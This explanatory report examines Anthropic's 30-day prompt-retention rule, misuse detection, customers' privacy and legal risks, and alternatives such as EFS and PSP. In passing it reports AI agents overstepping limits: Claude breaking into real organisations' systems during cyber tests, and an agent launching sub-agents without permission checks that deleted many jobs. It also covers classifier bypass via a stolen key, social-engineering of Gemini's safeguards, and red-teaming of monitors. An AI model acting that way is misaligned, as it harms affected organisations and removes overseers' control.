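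Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though The Next Web reports that a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The result is reassuring but depends on how well Sonnet 5 searched. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag would have given some idea of how many it missed.

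This episode supports keeping full text rather than only scores. The fault that disabled the classifiers also destroyed the record of flags, so a provider that had kept only scores would have had nothing to search. The episode also shows a limit of the 30-day rule. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic could search all of it because it had kept the contractors' transcripts for much longer than 30 days. If traffic was steady, a 30-day store would have held only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges.

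But the episode is a poor guide to what customers should accept. The contractors were paid to produce conversations for Anthropic, so Anthropic had a reason to keep the conversations, whereas a customer such as a hospital wants its patients' records kept private.

Customers might also worry about how long a basic control was off without anyone noticing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment, published while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Customers who rely on Anthropic's promises about who can read their data have reason to take that admission seriously, because an unnoticed setting could defeat an access control in the same way.

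Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic then reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He thinks the most likely serious use would have been distillation. The September report evidently does not count this as misuse of a Mythos-class model, and unauthorised access does not prove harm. But the logs again helped after someone outside the company had raised the alarm.

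### Stored records that nobody had searched

Stored data helps catch misuse only if someone reviews it. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its past cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic reports that the two organisations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. They might never have learned of them without the transcripts.

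The speed of the review also shows that Anthropic could have found the incidents earlier. Mowshowitz objects that the company did not notice them until events at OpenAI prompted it to search. The records came from Anthropic's own tests, so neither privacy nor a customer's contract prevented an earlier search.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents is also incomplete. According to ai.rud.is, the company's software examines every response from some common coding tools but only 0.2% of certain other traffic in which agents use tools, and researchers read about 50 of the most concerning cases a week. Sampling is a sensible way to save money and can reveal frequent behaviour, but it is a poor way to find one attacker among thousands of customers. Anthropic has not published equivalent figures for the text it stores from customers, so customers cannot tell how thoroughly it searches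 that text.

In another internal incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of sensitive computers. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs running there. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. An organisation whose agents did something similar under ZDR might face the same problem unless it kept its own logs.

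### What the enforcement figures show

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic (2026) publishes these totals on its transparency page but does not break the bans down by reason, model, type of customer or method of detection. The totals include bans for breaking its rules on which countries may use Claude, which have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. The 30-day rule was in force for only the last three weeks of the period, so the figures cannot show its effect.

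They do not give a false positive rate either. Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of all bans, but about 11% of those appealed. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned roughly 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be between these or outside them, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and people with several accounts may not bother.

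Anthropic gives more detail about child sexual abuse material. It sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same six months. About 84% of them came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Hash matching checks a single file as it arrives and doesn't require a history of the user's prompts. The same breakdown for other kinds of misuse would show how many cases Anthropic found by checking one request, by comparing several, or from an outside tip.

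Other companies' reports have similar limits. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google's threat researchers described in November 2025 how state-linked hackers had tried to get past Gemini's safeguards by posing as students or as players in a hacking competition. These accounts show that misuse also happens on rival services. But the number of networks each company reports can't show which one is better at detecting misuse, because either better detection or more criminal users would raise the number.

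### What a fair test would measure

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what share of misuse it catches, how many innocent customers it flags for each attacker, or how much either figure changes when it stores text. Anthropic could start to fix this with little effort by stating, for every case it publishes, what first drew its attention, how old the relevant text was, and whether the customer had ZDR. That would settle most of the uncertainty about the three-week theft without identifying the customer.

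Since September, some customers have used Fable under ZDR while others have accepted storage, but comparing the two groups could mislead. Anthropic approves the organisations that get ZDR, and these probably have better security and fewer dishonest users. Anthropic is also less likely to discover misuse in accounts whose text it does not keep, so ZDR accounts could show fewer confirmed cases even if attackers used them just as often.

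A fair test needs attacks that the testers know about from the start. Independent testers could run realistic but harmless attack campaigns against simulated networks, hidden in the traffic of companies that agreed to take part. Half would run through accounts with 30 days of storage and half through accounts with ZDR, and Anthropic's reviewers would not know which campaigns were tests. The testers would record how many campaigns Anthropic caught, how far each one got before it was caught, how many innocent accounts Anthropic flagged, and how much customer text its staff had to read. The test could also include accounts for which Anthropic stores only classifier scores, only suspicious text, or everything for seven days.

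The test would not have to be very large. Suppose Anthropic caught 80% of the campaigns with storage and 60% without it. About 80 campaigns in each group would usually be enough to show that the difference was not due to chance. A smaller difference would take more campaigns to detect. A fair estimate of how often innocent customers trigger an alarm would also require a large amount of ordinary traffic.

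Anthropic already does some of this for its internal monitors. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat them and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has also measured the effect of its second round of alert filtering, which, according to Mowshowitz, reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alerts. Customers would need the same kind of figures for their own traffic to judge whether 30 days of storage helps catch enough misuse to be worth accepting.

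## What do customers risk when their prompts are stored?

Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a copy of a customer's recent work usually sits on computers the customer does not control. A thief could steal that copy, the provider's staff could read it, or a court could demand it. Storing it may also break promises the customer made to its own clients, or give useful information to a supplier that competes with the customer. The case against the rule, like much of the case for it, rests mostly on predictions. Anthropic had security incidents in 2026, but it says the outsiders who got into its business systems that October did not reach customers' conversations.

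### What a month of prompts contains

People using a chatbot decide what to paste in, but an agent's software selects most of what goes into its prompts. An agent repairing a bank's payments program opens whatever files look relevant, and their text becomes part of its prompts. Because the software generally resends earlier material at each step, the stored prompts can contain the same file many times, before and after each edit.

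In June, a commenter called pseudosavant wrote on the forum Hacker News, under lebovic's post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, that "all traffic" from an agent is basically the customer's entire codebase. To take hypothetical figures, if a developer's agent read 500,000 tokens of new material a day and a line of code took about 10 tokens, the agent would send the provider about a million lines over 20 working days. A real agent would often return to the same files, but fifty developers with such agents could easily cover most of a company's code in a month. Agents in other departments may read contracts, insurance claims, engineering designs or patients' notes.

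The log may also contain passwords. Forrester warned in June that coding agents inherit a developer's access to source code and cloud credentials. An agent that opens a configuration file containing a password sends that password to the provider.

The answers can be as sensitive as the prompts. For example, a bank may use Fable to search its own source code for security flaws. The stored outputs could then include a list of flaws the bank has not yet fixed, which would save a thief much of the work of finding them.

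Customers who keep zero data retention (ZDR) for their most sensitive work cannot use Fable for it, even though a stronger model might help most with that work.

### Theft from the provider

Storing prompts increases how much an intruder can steal in a short time. If a provider stores nothing, an intruder can capture only the text that passes through during the break-in. If it keeps text for 30 days, an intruder who is caught after one day may have taken 31 days of it. A store of many companies' work is also a more attractive target than any one company's records.

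In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, pay and job-offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said it never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

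Some customer information apparently did get out. *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*, Monakhova's report for the Russian business site RB.ru, mentions the personal data of employees and clients in its headline. This does not contradict Anthropic, since sales software normally holds customers' contact details, not their prompts.

The "under 12 hours" in the headlines makes the break-in sound easier than it was, because it covers only the successful phase, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days failing to get into Anthropic's own software. Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access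 the same day. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, while Anthropic accuses it of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all its tests.

The incident is weak evidence that someone could steal stored prompts, because the intruders' attacks on Anthropic's own software failed and the systems they entered did not contain the prompts. It is better evidence that Anthropic's security depends partly on its suppliers. Customer details could also leave the protected store if, for example, a reviewer discussed a flagged case in a staff chat. Cathedral's agents did reach Slack messages.

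Two other exposures in 2026 involved no break-in. In March, Anthropic left draft announcements in an unsecured data store. It told Fortune (2026) that the cause was human error in setting up its publishing software and that no customer data was involved. In July, *Tons of Peoples' Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) reported that strangers could find people's Claude conversations through Google. Users had created links to share the conversations, and search engines could index those links once someone had posted them publicly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *think before you link* lists the conversations' reported contents, including proprietary research, health information, API keys and US Social Security numbers. The July case shows how sensitive stored conversations can be, though it does not show that the 30-day store is insecure.

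Automatic deletion limits what a thief can take to the most recent month of text, plus any older text that Anthropic has flagged or must keep by law. It does not erase copies the thief has already made. Customer-managed encryption keys offer more protection, but only to organisations that Anthropic considers eligible. A thief who copied the encrypted files without the key could not read them, but one who took control of the scanning software might, because that software has to decrypt the text to look for misuse. If someone noticed the theft in time, the customer could withdraw the key to protect whatever the thief had not yet read.

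### Reading by the provider's staff

Anthropic's reviewers see mainly what the classifiers flag, and the Fable classifiers look for hacking and dangerous biology. At a bank, the classifiers probably flag the security team's work, and at a drug company they may flag research on viruses. An outsider can therefore end up reading some of the customer's most confidential text, even when the flagged work is innocent.

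Anthropic's short list of approved reviewers and its tamper-proof access log limit this risk. The log should discourage snooping and would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it cannot stop an approved reviewer from remembering a secret or photographing a screen. Anthropic offers access logs to eligible organisations, but other customers have to trust Anthropic to check the logs itself.

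Some companies must restrict certain information to named or trained people, so they have a problem if anyone else reviews prompts containing it, however trustworthy that reviewer is. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted, particularly in regulated industries, wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees.

Anthropic described the security and privacy design of its data retention and review in a technical white paper. According to Anthropic's original help page, the paper covers the privacy controls and the threat model for the stored data (the kinds of attack the design should withstand). Forrester says it also explains when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The July version of the help page still referred to the paper, but the current version doesn't mention it. Anthropic has also dropped its June statement that reviewers' tools prevent copying, so customers who rely on the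 paper have reason to ask the company whether it still describes the system.

An outside audit would be more useful than either document. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted around the end of August that neither company had published an independent audit of its newer monitoring design.

### Demands by courts and governments

A court can order a provider to keep text it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence of people using ChatGPT to get the publishers' articles.

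The order applied to people and companies who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It covered consumer accounts and API customers on ordinary terms, whose text OpenAI would otherwise have deleted within 30 days. The judge soon clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The company went back to its normal deletion practices, but the data it had already set aside remained stored. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026. The conversations came from consumer accounts, so this second order did not affect businesses.

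The best-documented risk is that a court can override a provider's deletion schedule, as one did when it made OpenAI keep text from people outside the lawsuit. The effect on business customers was milder than it might have been, because OpenAI held the preserved data separately and the publishers never received the business text. But an API customer that had promised its own clients deletion within 30 days could not keep that promise, and could do little about it.

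Anthropic's deletion promise has the same weakness, since it excludes data that the law requires Anthropic to keep. Customer-managed keys help only a little, because a customer that withdrew its key to defeat a court order could face penalties for destroying evidence.

Governments can also demand stored text. American investigators can get a warrant for it, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider may have to hand over data even if it stores that data in another country. If a government sought the same material directly from the customer, the customer would usually know about the demand and could object.

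Forrester suggested that the 30-day period "lines up" with a White House executive order under which AI companies may voluntarily share new models with the government before release. It concluded that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The evidence for a connection is thin, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns access to models rather than customers' prompts, and 30 days was already Anthropic's usual limit for business data. Customers have more reason to be concerned that the government could obtain their prompts with an ordinary warrant.

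### A supplier that may also compete

Many companies that buy Claude also compete with Anthropic. For example, Cognition and Factory sell AI agents that write software, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and Microsoft sells a coding assistant. If such a company uses Fable to develop its next product, the stored text may reveal what the product does before the company announces it.

Anthropic could in theory benefit from stored prompts without training a model on them. Someone who read a rival's flagged prompts might learn which features the rival was building or where Claude was failing its customers. According to Forrester, Anthropic promised in June to use the data only for safety. The limits on reviewers and the access log support this promise, because they should make it hard for a product team to browse the text. None of the reported objections to the rule included evidence that Anthropic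 had used stored prompts against a competitor.

Outsiders cannot easily check the promise, though, and the definition of "safety" is broad enough to include some work that also makes Fable a better product, such as reducing false positives, which is one of Anthropic's stated purposes. A competitor might accept the rule for routine work but keep its unreleased designs away from Fable.

### Promises to the customer's own clients

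Storing prompts can harm a company even if nobody steals or reads them. Suppose a payroll firm's contract with its clients says that only three named suppliers will hold their employees' data. If one of the firm's developers pastes a payroll file into Fable, and Anthropic or a cloud company stores it, the firm has broken that contract, whatever happens to the file afterwards.

To avoid this, the firm would have to tell its clients and amend its contracts first. For a company with thousands of clients, this can take far longer than adopting the model, and some may refuse. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, said in Anthropic's September announcement that it promises every customer confidentiality and that the hard part was offering new models "under the strictest data guarantees".

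A company can also have its data stored without choosing to use Fable. Forrester warned that any supplier, including one whose software the company already uses, could turn on a Mythos-class model overnight. A hospital might refuse the 30-day rule while its billing company accepts it. The hospital therefore needs to know which models its suppliers use, and its contracts may need to require suppliers to ask before changing models. None of Anthropic's protections addresses this risk, because Anthropic deals with the billing company and may not know that the hospital exists.

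### Does the law forbid 30-day storage?

The main privacy and banking rules let most regulated companies use a supplier that stores data, but make them responsible for choosing the supplier and controlling what it does. Some documents are harder to share lawfully, and private contracts can impose an outright ban where the law does not.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when prompts contain information about identifiable people. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The law sets no number of days, so a company that keeps such data for 30 days must be able to justify that period. Anthropic has not published evidence that 30 days works better than seven, which makes the longer period harder to justify, though the GDPR recognises protecting computer systems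 from attack as a legitimate purpose.

The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic describes itself in its *Privacy Policy* as a processor when it handles personal data for commercial customers, who are the controllers. A processor needs a contract that limits what it may do and must get permission before passing the data to other suppliers.

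The 30-day rule leaves Anthropic's "processor" label open to challenge. Anthropic decided to store the text, chose the period and set the purpose, which includes protecting people other than the customer. A processor that determines its own purposes becomes a controller for that part of the work, and a European regulator could conclude that Anthropic has done so. Anthropic would then need its own legal basis for storing the data, and the customer would need one for sharing it. Storing or sharing health data would also require one of the GDPR's narrower exceptions for sensitive information. Anthropic could answer that customers instruct it to store the text when they turn on retention, but customers must give that instruction to get the model.

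Under the GDPR, 30-day storage mostly means more paperwork: a revised contract, updated records, a check on transfers outside Europe and probably a formal risk assessment. If stored prompts were stolen from the provider, the customer would normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its regulator. ZDR avoids some of this work, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* points out that it does not resolve every data protection or sovereignty requirement.

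A hospital covered by HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, may let a supplier store patients' records if the supplier signs a business associate agreement. The supplier must protect the records, use them only as the agreement and the law permit, and report breaches. Without such an agreement, the hospital generally may not send identifiable records to the supplier, even if the supplier deletes them immediately. The hospital therefore has to confirm that its agreement covers Fable, the 30-day storage and any human review.

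Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, argues that zero data retention (ZDR) simplifies this work because the provider doesn't keep patient data. The drawback, it says, is that if someone inside the hospital misuses the model, investigators have only the hospital's own logs as evidence. Some customers may therefore want a month of history, but they can store it themselves.

**Legal privilege.** Privilege lets a client keep certain communications with a lawyer out of court, and a client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. In the United States, privilege usually survives sharing with a supplier that helps the lawyer and is bound to secrecy, so thirty-day storage alone is unlikely to destroy it. An opponent would have a better argument if the provider's staff read the documents for the provider's own purposes, since that doesn't help the lawyer advise the client, and a law firm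 has good reason to avoid having this tested in its own case.

Lawyers have a separate, broader duty to keep confidential nearly everything they learn from representing a client. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them to find out how an AI tool uses what they enter, and to get the client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that learns from it. Anthropic's promise not to train on business data helps, but a lawyer must still make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access and may need the client's consent for other reasons. The client's instructions, or a court order limiting who may receive the other side's documents, can forbid storage outright.

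**Bank rules on suppliers.** In joint guidance issued in 2023, American bank regulators said they expect banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate suitable terms and monitor the supplier afterwards. The guidance does not ban outside storage. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to keep a register of their technology contracts. Those must specify where the supplier will store and process data. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier.

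The rules for a few kinds of bank document come closer to a ban. Regulators' confidential reports on a bank remain subject to the regulators' own rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, lets a bank share such material with a consultant only if the consultant agrees in writing not to use it for anything except the contracted service. A provider that scanned the material for its own safety purposes might break that agreement. Banks must also control who sees information that could move a share price, such as plans for an unannounced merger. A bank could meet both requirements by keeping these documents away from Fable, but it would have to be sure that its agents never opened them.

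### What customers did in 2026

*Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026, The Verge) reported that, within a day of the launch, Microsoft had left Fable 5 out of the models employees could select in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Employees could still use every other Claude model because those ran under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft's lawyers were examining the new terms and were mainly concerned about customer data and confidential information. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Fable 5 to its own customers through Copilot and Foundry.

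Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft did not comment in time for publication. Reuters attributed its report to The Verge, so it does not independently confirm the story. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the restriction as temporary, which fits a legal review better than a final refusal. The episode shows that even a company that was selling the model and had large legal and security teams could not accept the terms immediately, but not that Microsoft judged storage unsafe.

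The ARC Prize Foundation objected for a different reason. It tests AI models on puzzles and keeps some of the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. To test Fable 5, it would have had to send those questions to Anthropic, the model's developer, and let the company store them. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that the foundation declined to run its verified tests. No privacy law protects the puzzles, but one leak could make the test unreliable for every model. Deleting the questions after 30 days would not help if someone had already copied them. The refusal also deprived the public of an independent measurement of a powerful new model.

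The same article reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gave no number. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it expected customers used to zero data retention to dislike the rule, and that it might lose business to rivals that did not adopt a similar one.

Other customers supported the rule, at least in public. The version of the June help page that Anthropic published on launch day quoted the security chief of Databricks, a data company, who strongly supported the new safeguards, and the security chief of Stripe, a payments company, who praised Anthropic's openness about how it handled and retained data. Anthropic chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought. By September, Stripe was also welcoming Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it said would let it use the covered models while keeping the logs in its own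 AWS environment. That suggests Stripe had found the original terms difficult for at least some of its work.

The largest banks negotiated terms for storing and reviewing their data. Anthropic worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight members helped decide who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what the automated review could see, and when a person could read the text. Wells Fargo said the resulting arrangement kept its logs in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic operated the detection.

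Anthropic says the companies it consulted generally understood the security value of retention and objected mainly to another company holding the text and its employees reading it. These banks did not ask Anthropic to stop looking for misuse. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes ZDR as what most regulated buyers wanted, so the banks may have settled for less than their first choice.

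Anthropic says its talks included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and a quarter of the Fortune 100. A small law firm or clinic may have equally strict duties to its clients or patients, but it has much less power to change a supplier's terms.

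## Can misuse be detected without the provider holding the data?

The banks that negotiated with Anthropic got a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which the customer holds the text and Anthropic's software searches it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) divides the work in a similar way. Either system should be able to detect misuse spread over many of one customer's requests without letting the provider's staff read them. Both work best when the customer wants to catch the culprit, such as someone who stole its key. They work much less well when the customer is misusing the model itself, because it holds the evidence and receives the alert.

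### How EFS works

Suppose the bank with the faulty payments program uses Fable under EFS and buys it directly from Anthropic. In the public beta, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The bank sets aside storage in its own account with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. It decides who may open the files, turns on audit logging and encrypts the files with its own key.
2. A developer sends a request. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as usual, and the model answers.
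3. The prompt and output go to the bank's storage. Anthropic calls what it sends there "Sealed Safety Data". It says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, Pogorelec reported.
4. Automated systems read a rolling window of the stored traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen keys, and for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.
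5. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect it from the bank's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software where it already gathers security alerts.
6. The team looks up the conversations in the bank's own store and decides whether anyone misused the model.

Because a Safety Case contains no conversation text, the bank can circulate it among its security staff without showing them a client's file. But someone still has to read the conversations to judge the case. If the conversations concern an unannounced merger, the bank may have to find a reviewer cleared to know about it.

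The length of the window matters because the monitor cannot find a pattern in text that the customer has already deleted. Covered Models require 30 days of storage, but The Stack reported in September that customers would hold the data under their own retention policies. Both can be true if 30 days is a minimum. If customers may delete the data sooner, the monitor could miss a slow campaign.

Anthropic's statements about flagged text are harder to reconcile. Its staff cannot review conversations under EFS, and it says it keeps no copy. Yet its developer documentation, under "Retention regardless of arrangement", allows it to keep a flagged session for up to two years even under zero data retention (ZDR), and the same page treats EFS as a form of ZDR. Perhaps the exception covers only text that a real-time classifier flags on arrival, or perhaps Anthropic wrote it for the older arrangement.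 A bank that chose EFS to keep its text off Anthropic's servers needs to settle this in its contract.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS. The customer pays its cloud provider to store the data, read and write it, and move it out of the cloud. These charges are probably small. If a bank's agents produced 200 gigabytes of text a month, storing it would cost about $5 at typical prices, and moving all of it out of the cloud once would cost about $20. A monitor outside the cloud that reread the whole month's text every day could therefore cost around $600 a month.

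Staff will probably cost more, because the customer now needs people to review the alerts, as Help Net Security pointed out. Suppose the bank has 50,000 conversations a day. One false alert per 10,000 conversations would mean five a day, which one person could handle. At 1.5%, the rate at which the 2026 research monitor interrupted harmless conversations, there would be 750 a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 16 people working full time. For a small firm to use Anthropic's system, it must raise far fewer false alerts than the research monitor did.

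EFS customers also lose some features. They cannot submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch service or use its service for running agents on their behalf. Customers who use their own encryption key with a Covered Model also lose structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a format that other software can read. As under the older ZDR, the API does not reliably block other features that the arrangement does not cover, such as file uploads.

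### When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, where the cloud company operates the safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems do not need access to the customer's storage, and the customer does not have to approve Anthropic as another company that handles its data.

The bank must then trust one company with more, since Amazon would run the model, the storage, the monitor and probably the key service. Holding its own key still gives the bank a log of each use and a way to cut off access, but the key protects it less from Amazon than it would from an outside company. A bank that already keeps its customer accounts on Amazon's servers may find this an easy choice.

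Splitting the monitoring also makes an attacker's full activity harder to see. Someone who uses one stolen key on Bedrock, another on Google Cloud and a third with Anthropic appears in three separate systems. Anthropic promised in September that customers would get equivalent controls on each platform. Those controls would not let Amazon's monitor compare its traffic with Google's, and the platforms could still adopt new detection methods at different speeds.

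### How PSP works

OpenAI described PSP in its August preview, before the technical paper it had promised for September. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, said early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. It also said that Glean, an enterprise search company, and Abridge, which makes software for doctors, were helping to shape the system.

Under PSP, text from ZDR customers stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with a key the customer controls. OpenAI staff would have no copy of the key, though the automated monitor would still need some way to decrypt the text.

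In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, such as an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop. When the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. For example, OpenAI might learn that an account set off a high-severity alert for cyberattacks, but not which network was involved or what anyone typed.

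OpenAI then decides whether to take enforcement action. Its staff cannot read the text even after a flag. The customer can investigate using its own records and choose to share some of them to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate verified abuse.

An alert that contains only a category and a severity can reveal very little. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five severity levels, there would be 100 possible alerts. Distinguishing them takes fewer than seven bits, less than computers normally use to store one typed letter. An alert could still be embarrassing, since it might reveal that a drug company was working on a dangerous virus, but it could not contain the company's research.

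The table compares four arrangements. "Plain ZDR" is the older kind, with no stored copy for a monitor to search.

| | Plain ZDR | 30-day provider storage | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Nobody, apart from exceptions such as flagged sessions | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's key (in development) |
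| Who can read it? | Software, while handling the request | Software, and approved staff in limited circumstances | Software and the customer's staff | Software and the customer's staff |
| Who learns of a flag? | The provider | The company that runs the monitoring | The customer receives the Safety Case | The customer in full; OpenAI learns the category and severity |
| Who can act? | The provider | The provider, after reading the text if necessary | The customer investigates; real-time blocking continues | The customer investigates; OpenAI can also enforce its rules |
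| Can activity be linked across customers? | Only through scores, billing and similar records | Yes, by comparing text held in the same system | Only if software compares separate customers' stores | Only if software compares separate customers' text |

EFS and PSP differ mainly in what the provider learns from a pattern that appears only across multiple requests. In Anthropic's September announcement, the flag goes directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". OpenAI receives enough information to suspend an account but not enough to check whether the monitor was right.

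### Is "zero retention" a fair name?

Anthropic's documentation now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". CX Today quotes the company's claim that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", but EFS requires a copy of every prompt to exist.

In August, after the first reports of Anthropic's plan, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that the plan changed only where a mandatory copy is kept, not whether one has to exist. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, suggested "zero data custody" as a more accurate description, because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data.

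Anthropic can defend the name if it is read literally, because it always defined ZDR by what Anthropic stored, and it says it stores nothing after the transfer under EFS. Customers on plain ZDR could always keep their own logs, as many large companies do. MindStudio's objection also partly applies to plain ZDR, since Anthropic's software has to read a prompt to answer it. But under EFS, the software can read the prompt again days or weeks later.

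Whether the name misleads a customer depends on why the customer wanted ZDR. EFS provides most of what is needed by a payroll firm that promised its clients not to add another company to its list of data holders, or by a bank worried about a break-in at Anthropic. It doesn't do the same for a law firm that wanted no record to exist, because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the stored prompts from the firm itself, and deleting them may be illegal once the firm expects a lawsuit. A thief who gets into the firm's cloud account could also find a month of its work in one place.

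Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers can keep prompts and responses on their own servers. That describes the change more clearly than "zero data retention" does, although customers usually rent space on servers owned by Amazon or Google.

OpenAI's terminology raises a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI uses "ZDR" only for the option in which the customer stores the text, not for encrypted storage on OpenAI's servers. But PSP also needs stored text to compare, so even if OpenAI has "kept" ZDR, a customer may now have to keep a copy itself.

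### How can software read what staff cannot?

The monitor has to decrypt the text, so a promise that staff cannot read it depends on who can use the monitor's access and who can change what the monitor does.

The simplest method is to let a program, but no employee, open the data. Cloud companies already let customers do this, because their systems give programs their own identities, much as employees have accounts. Typically, one key encrypts the file, and a second key, which never leaves the cloud's key service, encrypts the first. To read the file, the program sends the service a request to decrypt the first key. The service checks the program's permission, decrypts the key and logs the request.

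Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes an arrangement of this kind for chats, projects and files. The customer creates the key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company's audit log records everything Anthropic does with the key. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* includes a step that gives Anthropic access to the key. A customer can therefore control the key and still let Anthropic's software use it at any time.

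The log would let a bank investigate if the monitor suddenly opened ten times as many files as usual. But it shows only that the monitor used the key, not what it did with the text. Someone at Anthropic who could alter the monitor might make it copy conversations elsewhere. Anthropic can make this difficult, for instance by requiring two people to approve every change, but the customer has to trust Anthropic to do so.

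Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by running the program in a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the program's memory and is designed to keep out other software on the machine, including the software the data centre's operator uses to manage it. An administrator who inspects the memory should see only scrambled data. In 2025, however, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from these protected areas with equipment costing less than $1,000. This weakness matters here because the provider or its cloud partner has physical access to the servers.

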